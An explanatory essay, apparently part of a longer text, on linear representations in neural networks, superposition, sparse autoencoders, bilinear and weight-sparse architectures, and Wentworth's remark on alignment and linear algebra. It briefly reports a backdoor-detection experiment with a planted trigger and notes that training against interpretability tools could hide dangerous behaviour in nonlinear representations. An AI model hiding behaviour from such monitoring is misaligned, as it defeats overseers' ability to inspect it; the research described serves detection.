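Beren Millidge, whose word lists from GPT-2 appeared earlier, made a much broader argument in the 2023 post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, which lists some fifteen kinds of evidence. In image generators, moving an internal vector along a straight line adds sunglasses or longer hair to a face. Linear probes find a fair amount of information, and removing a linear subspace can often erase a concept. Rank-1 edits to weight matrices can change what a model says about a fact. Adding LoRA changes together, averaging checkpoints from one training run, or merging models fine-tuned from the same start usually produces a working model.

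Millidge estimated that networks are about "90% linear" in their feature representations, but called the number completely uncalibrated. In this picture, a nonlinear encoder turns the input into a vector of features, which one can add and scale with sensible results, and a nonlinear decoder turns the vector into the output. When a reader asked what was supposed to be linear, Millidge answered that the map from input to output clearly is not.

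The list is impressive as a whole, but only part of it bears on that picture. Sunglasses, probes and erased subspaces are evidence about activations. Averaging and merging models is evidence about weights. Fine-tuned models stay close to their starting point, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so merging could work even if no concept were a direction. (Millidge also offered the neural tangent kernel as a possible explanation, and conceded in the comments that it was a bad one in its specifics.)

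In the comments, one reader called the circumstantial evidence a non sequitur. Another argued that machine learning researchers know linear algebra better than any other tool, and may see linear structure everywhere because they look for nothing else. This second objection is hard to dismiss, because a linear probe can find only what is linearly readable, and its successes don't show how much it misses. Without a list of all the features, we can't calculate a share such as "90%". Millidge had already named a similar problem as the way the argument could fail. People might notice only the linear features, and training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations.

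Models can also learn some facts without representing them in the simplest linear way. Lee and colleagues discuss attempts to predict the activations for a capital by applying one matrix and offset to the activations for its country, and likewise for other relations. This works in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose members often appear together in the training data. It fails for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, even though an earlier study found that models had learned both kinds of relation well.

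A layer can also score high for linearity because it changes its input very little. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the activations of successive layers, with a similarity score of 0.99. The score dropped when they removed the residual part, and they explain that each layer adds only a short vector. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream, the cosine between the stream before and after is about 0.995, however nonlinear the layer's computation is.

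### More features than dimensions

A language model needs far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. With superposition it can store them anyway, by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The smallest example puts three features into a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, giving the correct reading, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the reading is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each feature seems half as strong as it is. Superposition causes little error when few features occur at once, and the error grows as more of them do.

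An SVD of the activations can't recover these three directions. It returns at most two, and they have to be perpendicular. If the three features occur equally often, one at a time, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane. The two singular values are then equal, so any perpendicular pair is a valid answer, as with the tied singular values discussed earlier. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, an SVD gives at most 768 directions. If the model uses 10,000 features, at least 9,232 of them have no singular direction of their own, and the directions the SVD returns may be mixtures of features.

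How many features can fit depends on how one wants to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are present at once, stored linearly in d dimensions. If any method of reading is allowed, classical results say that d needs to grow only like k·log(m/k). If every feature must have a linear probe that reads it to within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that

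$$d\;\lesssim\;k^2\log m\quad\text{is enough, and}\quad d\;\gtrsim\;\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\quad\text{is necessary,}$$

up to constants that depend on the error. Going from 10,000 features to 100 million only doubles log m. Doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

In the proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough, the square comes from interference between features. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other feature that is present. To keep the total error below ε with k features present, each unwanted dot product has to stay below ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed for that grows with the square of k/ε. In a 768-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. Nine other features at full strength would then change a reading by about 0.11 if their errors partly cancel, and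 by about 0.32 if the errors all have the same sign. These theorems establish what is possible, not how many features a real model stores. They show that a model can store a feature linearly without any linear probe being able to read it well.

Another reader of Millidge's post suggested that superposition may also lead networks to use linear features. Suppose interference adds 0.1 to a feature's reading. If the model uses the reading as it is, the error is always 0.1. If it uses the square, the error is 0.21 when the feature has strength 1 and 0.61 when it has strength 3. With a nonlinear code, the error from the same interference depends on the feature's strength, which makes it hard to correct. The reader had no proof that linear codes are the most robust.

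### Sparse dictionaries

To find more directions than dimensions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. It computes a long list of feature strengths z and rebuilds the activations from them,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+c),\qquad \hat h=b+W_{\text{dec}}z.$$

Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most strengths at zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's entries. There can be many more entries than dimensions, and they need not be perpendicular. A dictionary with three entries could recover the three directions in the plane, because each input would then need only one entry.

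*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. Anthropic later trained a dictionary with 13 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its activation steered the model's answers towards the bridge.

Even 13 million features seems to be far too few. Anthropic noted in 2024 that the dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that there are at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, and suspected that finding the rarest ones may be practically impossible. Those rare features could be the ones that matter to someone looking for a dangerous behaviour that almost never occurs.

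The penalty causes other failures. One active entry adds less to the penalty than two, so an entry for Paris may come to include the direction for "city", and the general "city" entry then stays at zero on texts about Paris. Researchers call this absorption. A general feature may also split into many narrow ones. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that the meaning of an entry depends on which other entries are active, so studying entries one by one can be misleading. They also point out that sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions. If a concept lies on a curve, the dictionary covers the curve with many separate entries, without indicating that they belong together.

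### Days of the week lie on a circle

The best-known curved features come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. An idealised version puts Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round. Adding one day is then multiplication by

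$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.62&-0.78\\0.78&0.62\end{pmatrix},$$

and applying R seven times leads back to the start. On a single line, adding a day would be a fixed step, and no fixed step takes Monday to Tuesday and also takes Sunday back to Monday. R has no real eigenvectors either, so there is no direction in the plane that it only rescales.

So one direction can't hold the days of the week, but linear algebra still describes what happens to them, at least as long as the number of days is fixed. If both the day and the number vary, the matrix depends on the number. When the day has angle a and the number has angle b, the first coordinate of the answer is

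$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b,$$

which multiplies coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other. This is bilinear, like an attention score, and a purely linear layer can't compute it.

The circle refutes one of Olah's two ideas, that each feature has one dimension. It is compatible with the other, that features add and scale, since each point on the circle can define its own ray from the centre, and the whole plane can be nearly perpendicular to other features. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) proposes a weaker hypothesis, in which activations are sums of one point from each of several nearly perpendicular sets, only some of which are rays. For example, a circle in two dimensions and a ray in a third add up to the surface of a half-open cylinder. The GRU, an older kind of network, is a harder case. Lee and colleagues list it as storing a token's position in concentric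 layers. There the length of a vector helps determine the position, whereas in a linear code it should indicate only how strongly a feature is present.

Researchers have since found many more curves. Numbers used in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and other studies report curves for years, ages, temperatures and the number of characters in a line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests whether such curves matter by moving activations along them, from the average for one value to the average for the next. When models had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe a temperature in words, their answers changed smoothly as the activations moved. Ordinary steering would move the activations in a straight line instead. On the idealised circle of days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22%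 as far from the centre as any day, while the midpoint of the curve lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

But a model whose activations form a curve may not need the curve for every task. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that linear representations play a causal role when Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, compares numbers, even though its representations of numbers also have a curved structure. If a model represented each number t as the point (cos t, sin t, t) on a spiral, it would need only the third coordinate to decide which of two numbers is larger.

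Linear algebra can also describe some curved features. Dooms and colleagues replace each direction in the dictionary with a quadratic function $x^{T}Wx$, where x is the vector of activations and W is a symmetric matrix. If W is the identity, the function is the squared distance from the origin, which is the same at every point on a circle centred there. In general, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of W describe the shape that the function picks out. These quadratic features reconstructed language models' activations with lower error when they could combine several directions. In an earlier version of this work, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years using only the autoencoder's weights. But quadratic functions are a narrow class, and a spiral or a more irregular curve may need something else.

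### If any nonlinear reading is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with dropping the assumption of linearity and looking for features with whatever nonlinear function finds them best. It studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. In the indirect object task from earlier, "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A proposed algorithm might first work out whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and then pick the name. Researchers search for an invertible function φ that rewrites the activations so that some coordinates encode the pattern. They then copy the values of these coordinates from one sentence's activations into another's, undo φ, and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

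If φ can be any invertible function, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every algorithm for a task then passes the test on every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations, and that at each layer some activations lead to each possible output. Roughly, φ can be chosen to identify every input from its activations. Copying coordinates produces new combinations, and φ can also be chosen to match each of them to activations that make the network give the desired answer, so the algorithm passes because of the choice of φ.

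In their experiments, this happened with functions that one can train in practice. On the indirect object task, nonlinear functions reached 100% agreement with the algorithm in Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear functions came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. In a small network for comparing pairs of vectors, nonlinear functions exceeded 80% agreement when the network's weights were random.

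The theorem allows φ to memorise everything, so it does not guarantee that φ will work on new inputs. But the experimental scores come from sentences left out of training, so memorisation does not fully explain them. For one of the algorithms in the vector task, the score stayed at about 50% with every function tested. Researchers who allow only linear functions will miss features that the network represents in other ways, but those who allow powerful nonlinear functions can find features that aren't there. No one has a principled rule for how powerful the functions should be. Assuming linearity is useful here because it restricts what an analyst can find, whether or not the assumption is true.

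Linear functions can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear search can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for grammatical number, and the model writes a plural verb when this coordinate is positive. A second coordinate records the subject's gender, but the model never uses it. "The man" gives (−1, −2) and "The woman" gives (−1, 2), so both get a singular verb. If an analyst replaces the first sentence's component along (1, 1) with the second sentence's, the first sentence's activations change by (2, 2) to (1, 0), and the model writes a plural verb. The analyst's choice of direction has made gender appear to control the verb.

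They found such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a linear function (a rotation followed by an adjustable 2×2 matrix on two of the coordinates) let the subject's gender control whether the verb was plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the "carry" in two-digit addition. Copying a "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and they found two dimensions in which such swaps usually worked. But deleting these two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components might have made up for the loss, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these dimensions.

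Another reason for caution about both features is that the inputs differed along one direction while the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. When the researchers repeated the search for ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The evidence that a direction represents a concept is stronger if a probe finds natural inputs spread out along it and steering along it also changes the output.

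## Can networks be built so that linear algebra covers the nonlinear part?

Linear algebra loses track of an ordinary network at the activation functions, which act on each neuron separately. Some researchers therefore design networks whose only nonlinear step is multiplication, because matrices can describe products exactly. The simplest design is the bilinear layer,

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A third matrix then maps the result back to the residual stream. This is the gated MLP layer of current language models without its activation function.

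### A matrix for every output

Let w and v be the rows of W and V that belong to one neuron. The neuron's value is

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^{T}(wv^{T})\,x.$$

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls $wv^T$ an interaction matrix, because its entry in row i and column j is the weight on $x_ix_j$. The layer's output in any direction is a weighted sum of its neurons' values, so it also has the form $x^TQx$, where Q is the sum of the neurons' interaction matrices with the same weights.

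Only the symmetric part of Q affects the output. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. The number $x^TAx$ equals its own transpose, $x^TA^Tx$, which is $-x^TAx$. Only zero equals its own negative, so A contributes nothing. (The argument fails for attention scores, where the vectors on the two sides come from different tokens.) A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so with eigenvectors $e_i$ of length one,

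$$x^{T}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2,$$

and no term mixes two eigenvectors.

The product x₁x₂ is the smallest example. It comes from a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), whose interaction matrix and symmetric part are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric part has eigenvalue ½ along (1, 1) and −½ along (1, −1), which gives

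$$x_1x_2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

At (2, 3) this is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Freezing one factor of the same product gave a matrix that depended on the input and on which factor was frozen. The eigenvectors are the same for every input and don't require choosing a factor to freeze.

A single bilinear neuron can also compute XOR. With w = v = (1, −1), it gives (a − b)², which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Its interaction matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, along (1, −1), so we can read what the neuron does from the matrix, which we could not do from the weight matrices in the ReLU version. Without biases, however, x and −x always produce the same output. Appending a constant 1 to the input fixes this by bringing back the linear and constant terms.

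### Digits and a negation

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits and computed the interaction matrix for each digit's output. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, drawn as images, pick out the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5 at slightly different heights, and the next two pick out the lower part of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to strokes that lower the output for 5. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg had earlier kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy (*Weight-based Decomposition*, 2024).

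The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. They are easy to compare because each can be translated back into pixels, which all the networks share. The residual streams of separately trained transformers have no such common basis.

The eigenvectors also showed signs of overfitting in networks trained without added noise, where they concentrated on odd pixels near the border. Pearce and colleagues used this to design patterns that made such a network misread digits. The patterns changed only border pixels that are active in less than 1% of images, and the researchers worked them out from the weights, without running the network.

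Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a problem with a known answer, a 2023 interpretability challenge that asked researchers to find the hidden rule behind an image classifier. The rule was to answer "true" if the image resembled a particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. They trained a bilinear network on this task, and its interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture. But their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which has ordinary activation functions. The rule also suits the method unusually well, since a squared dot product is the same for a pattern and its negative.

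In language models the method requires an extra step, because the directions worth examining in a middle layer are not known in advance. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on text, so the analysis no longer uses weights alone. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, they found a feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of words like "good" and "safe". The large entries of its interaction matrix connect negation features with features that predict words like "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the feature needs both, much like the product x₁x₂. As with that product, its two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so the two terms cancel. Adding "not" strengthens the positive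 term.

The two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only text where it was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In models with up to 335 million parameters, most features reached a correlation above 0.75 with two eigenvectors. However, these correlations depended heavily on how well the autoencoder was trained. Training one 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered reconstruction error, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, only from 0.17 to 0.15.

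### What leaving out the activation function costs

With the same amount of data, a bilinear version of the children's-story model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the standard gated layer. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. But bilinear layers ran faster, and after equal training time the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

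A transformer also contains softmax, which is not a product of linear maps. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, replaced it with the entry-by-entry product of two tables of query-key scores. In language models with about 500 million parameters, changing only the MLP layers made almost no difference. When both the MLP layers and the attention were changed, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The range is wide partly because the bilinear attention had more parameters and slower code. At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings that others had tuned for softmax.

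These comparisons measure how well models predict ordinary text. Performance could drop much more on the grid puzzles described earlier, where removing softmax made the score collapse. Nobody in that experiment tried replacing softmax with bilinear attention, so the size of the drop is unknown.

### Depth and the size of the tensor

A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratic functions of the input and produces terms of degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2ᴸ, which is 1,024 for ten layers. In principle we can still write the whole network as a single tensor, a table of numbers with more than two indices. But a network with 512 inputs and three layers would need a coefficient for every choice of eight inputs, or 512⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ numbers for each output.

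In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues decompose such a network one layer at a time. They start with the eigenvectors of the last layer's interaction matrix, treat each as an output direction of the previous layer, and compute a new set of eigenvectors for each. With 300 dimensions, two layers produce up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit. This number grows exponentially with depth, and they consider the procedure unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

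Some questions about the huge tensor don't require writing it out. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the similarity of two networks as the cosine between their tensors. The calculation is easiest to see with one bilinear neuron in each network. If their rows are w, v and w′, v′, the dot product of their symmetric interaction matrices is

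$$\tfrac12\big[(w\cdot w')(v\cdot v')+(w\cdot v')(v\cdot w')\big].$$

Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and another computes the same function with w and v swapped. Comparing their weights entry by entry gives a similarity of 0. The formula gives a dot product of ½(0·0 + 1·1) = ½. Each network's dot product with itself is also ½, so their similarity is 1, as it should be. For deeper networks, the table of dot products from one layer is used to calculate the next, so each layer takes only a few matrix multiplications, without forming the full tensor.

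For a single layer, the similarity is provably 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. The calculation is less reliable for deep networks because it corrects for swapped inputs only within each layer. For example, a two-layer network can compute x₁²x₂² either as the square of x₁x₂ or as x₁² times x₂². Both versions compute the same function, but their first layers have nothing in common, so the layer-by-layer formula gives a similarity of 0. A high score is therefore good evidence that two deep networks compute the same function, but networks that compute the same function in different ways can still score low.

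Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a hidden backdoor. They trained a one-layer classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The attack worked 96% of the time and left accuracy on clean images at 81%. They then measured how much less similar two checkpoints were when the attack came between them than when it did not. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for the raw weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity, which rose to 0.43 when they looked only at the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave a difference of 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger.

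This is an advantage because a backdoor is designed not to show on ordinary data. However, the test compares a model with its earlier checkpoints, which someone given a finished model may not have. The authors also acknowledge that their experiments mostly detect changes and do not show which components cause them. Their language model had two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 2.9 million parameters.

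### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the activation functions and made the matrices simpler. At each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Linear algebra covers no more of the network than before, but each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them. The zeros also make the individual coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, because rotating the coordinates would turn the zeros into nonzero weights.

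For 20 simple tasks in Python code, the researchers froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping it accurate. The remaining circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output.

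Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a clear diagram of the circuit.

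In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then asked how many single weights in such models have a simple explanation. They deleted one weight at a time, found the positions in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those positions, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

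| Model | Weights that passed on one new text sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for ordinary ones under a looser test. The stricter test lowers every figure but makes the sparse models' advantage much larger. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most only check for particular tokens.

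Sparsity reduces efficiency far more than bilinear layers do. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

### Singular values for nonlinear functions

A third approach leaves the network alone and extends the mathematics. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, study functions that send zero to zero and never lengthen a vector by more than some fixed factor. Any such function can be written as

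$$f(x)=U\Sigma\,v(x),$$

where U is a rotation or reflection, Σ contains positive singular values, and v is a nonlinear map that preserves length and never sends two inputs to the same place. They prove that most common architectures qualify after a shift of the origin. Transformers do so if the text length is fixed and the inputs are bounded.

The theorem is less informative than it sounds. For the small network that computes |x|, one can take

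$$\sigma=\sqrt2,\qquad v(x)=\left(\frac{|x|}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The vector v(x) has length |x|, its second entry identifies x, and multiplying its first entry by √2 gives |x|. But computing v(x) requires taking the absolute value, which was the whole difficulty. The singular value also isn't unique. The conditions hold with σ = 2 and v(x) = (|x|/2, √3x/2), and with any other σ above 1 given a suitable v, whereas a matrix has only one possible list of singular values. Brown and colleagues note that their general construction does not return a linear v when applied to a linear function.

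The idea is more useful when networks are trained in this form, with a final matrix K and everything before it forced to preserve length. As one class increasingly dominated the training images, the share of that class's signal along K's strongest singular direction rose from about 0.1 to about 0.95. This could help detect biased training data. But the measurement uses the ordinary SVD of the last weight matrix, and all the tests used small image classifiers.

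### Deployed models are built differently

The main objection to bilinear and sparse networks is that companies don't deploy them, so understanding them may not help with the models people use. *TensorLens* (Atad et al., 2026) expresses an ordinary transformer as one tensor, but that tensor changes with the input, as Golden's matrices do, while a bilinear network's tensor stays fixed.

One approach is to convert existing models. The activation function in SwiGLU is z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes z/2, a linear function, when β reaches zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. This increase is small, but the attention layers still used softmax,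 so the model was not fully bilinear.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose a compromise. They put a mild activation function back into the gate,

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{z-0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)}{1+0.5\,|z|},$$

where sgn(z) is 1 or −1 according to the sign of z. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for the bilinear version and 86.8% for SwiGLU. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer exactly. The function turns 0.1 into 0.09, which is close to linear, but it turns 10 into 1.7. The description is therefore worst for the largest values, which often matter most, and a recognisable picture of a digit doesn't show how large the error is.

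Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the two together with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they edited the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the edit, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. An edit for a second task had a weaker effect. The ordinary model had only four layers. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart for one narrow topic, such as deception, because covering everything would take too much compute.

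Others argue that these networks are useful even if the largest models never adopt them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues see them as test beds for interpretability methods, and Riggs suggests using them for narrow jobs where failure would do serious harm, such as driving a car. Both ideas assume that exact algebra makes a network understandable, which has been shown only for small examples. The work is also very new, and Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, count only a handful of studies that analyse language models through this kind of structure. Researchers who build bilinear transformers still find even small ones hard to reverse-engineer.

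## Does solving alignment require mastering linear algebra?

John Wentworth said in 2022, at workshops for people entering alignment research, "If you haven't solved alignment yet, you don't know enough linear algebra," according to Jay Bailey, a software engineer who attended. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, by Bailey, gives the quotation second-hand and without its context. Bailey found it unusually thought-provoking and planned to work through the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. A reader asked for an explanation of the remark. Wentworth didn't give one in that discussion, so Bailey offered a guess.

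Taken literally, the sentence means that anyone who knows enough linear algebra has solved alignment. It doesn't mean that solving alignment requires linear algebra, since it would still be true if someone solved alignment without knowing any. It is also hard to refute, because "enough" could mean "however much it takes to solve alignment". The sentence would then be true by definition, and so would the same sentence about chemistry. It is only informative if linear algebra is what alignment researchers are missing.

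### Getting the matrices into the right positions

Bailey's guess starts from the assumption that advanced AI will consist of neural networks. Alignment then means getting many matrices to have the values we want. Hopefully, some setting of the weights is aligned and some training process leads to it. Researchers have to work out which properties the system needs, express them mathematically, and make sure that training produces and preserves them. Bailey thought that at least the last two steps were linear algebra problems, which a "God of Linear Algebra" could solve.

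A commenter objected that you learn little from studying one layer in isolation, because the layers depend on each other through nonlinear activation functions. That is true, as the network that computes |x| showed. But Bailey's guess was about choosing all the weights together, not studying layers one at a time, and it has a different weakness.

A problem can involve matrices without being a linear algebra problem. A black-and-white photograph is a matrix of brightness values, but you can't tell from its rank and singular values whether the person in it is smiling. The standard methods of linear algebra are also fast. Solving n linear equations with n unknowns takes roughly n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by about eight. But checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no method this fast is likely to work in every case.

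Bailey's second step is to express the desired properties mathematically. A requirement such as "never deceives its users" concerns what the network does on all inputs, including those nobody has tried, and nobody knows how to write it as a condition on the weights. The matrices also have no single right position. Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so a layer with 100 neurons has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, equivalent arrangements. Conversely, a condition on singular values alone could not distinguish the earlier networks that computed different functions, namely |x|, −|x| and zero.

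For the training step, Bailey would be right if networks were linear in their weights. Take the model y = wx and two examples, one with x = 1 and y = 2 and one with x = 2 and y = 3. The value of w with the smallest squared error is

$$w=\frac{1\cdot2+2\cdot3}{1^2+2^2}=1.6,$$

and linear algebra gives a similar formula for any model that is linear in its weights. With two layers, y = w₂w₁x, every pair of weights whose product is 1.6 fits equally well, and the formula doesn't determine which pair training will reach. Once there are activation functions, there is generally no formula at all, and engineers have to search by gradient descent. Even in the simplest case, 1.6 is the right answer only if 2 and 3 were the right targets. Bailey's first step, deciding what the system should do, is the choice of those targets, and Bailey did not count it as linear algebra.

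One of Wentworth's exercises suggests that he did not see the problem as Bailey's guess describes it. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account of the workshops, describes an imaginary computer on a USB stick that finishes any program within microseconds. Such a computer could find the singular values of any matrix instantly. Participants had to sketch a program for it, such as one that finds the structures in a neural network that represent human concepts, or one that works out what a person means by an instruction and carries it out. The exercise was meant to reveal which obstacles remained, and the participant couldn't think of a concrete way to begin. The remaining obstacle was deciding what to compute. Mathematics might still help with that, since a new theorem could show what the program should look for.

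### A tool for nonlinear systems

The remark makes more sense as exaggerated advice to become fluent in a tool researchers often need. Bailey also reports Wentworth's view that much of the benefit of knowing a lot of mathematics is recognising problems. Someone who has seen many low-rank matrices will notice when a new problem contains one.

This reading fits what Wentworth later taught. *Applied Linear Algebra Lecture Series* describes six lectures on topics that Wentworth had needed for research and that courses often skip. Three of the four typical uses of linear algebra listed in the first lecture are approximations of something that may be nonlinear: a system of equations near a solution, a function of many variables near a peak or a low point, and a system that changes over time near a steady state.

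Linear algebra can show which steady states of a nonlinear system are stable. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate x(1 − x), so its steady states are x = 0 and x = 1. The derivative of this rate is 1 − 2x, which is −1 at x = 1, so a small deviation there shrinks, roughly as e^(−t). At x = 0 the derivative is 1, so a small deviation grows. With many quantities, the derivative becomes the Jacobian matrix, and the signs of the real parts of its eigenvalues show which small deviations shrink and which grow.

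The commenter's objection is much weaker against this use of linear algebra, which doesn't require the network to be linear. Nonlinearity still limits the results, because an approximation near one point can fail further away. For example, the Hessian's eigenvalues show when training becomes unstable but not how it recovers.

The workshops included an exercise of this kind. Participants trained a small classifier of handwritten digits and then tried to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of its Hessian. Alternatively, they could compute the SVD of a matrix J that contains the derivative of every output, on every input, with respect to every weight. The two are closely related. If the loss is half the squared error and the network fits every example perfectly, then

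$$H=J^{T}J,$$

so the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian H are the squares of J's singular values.

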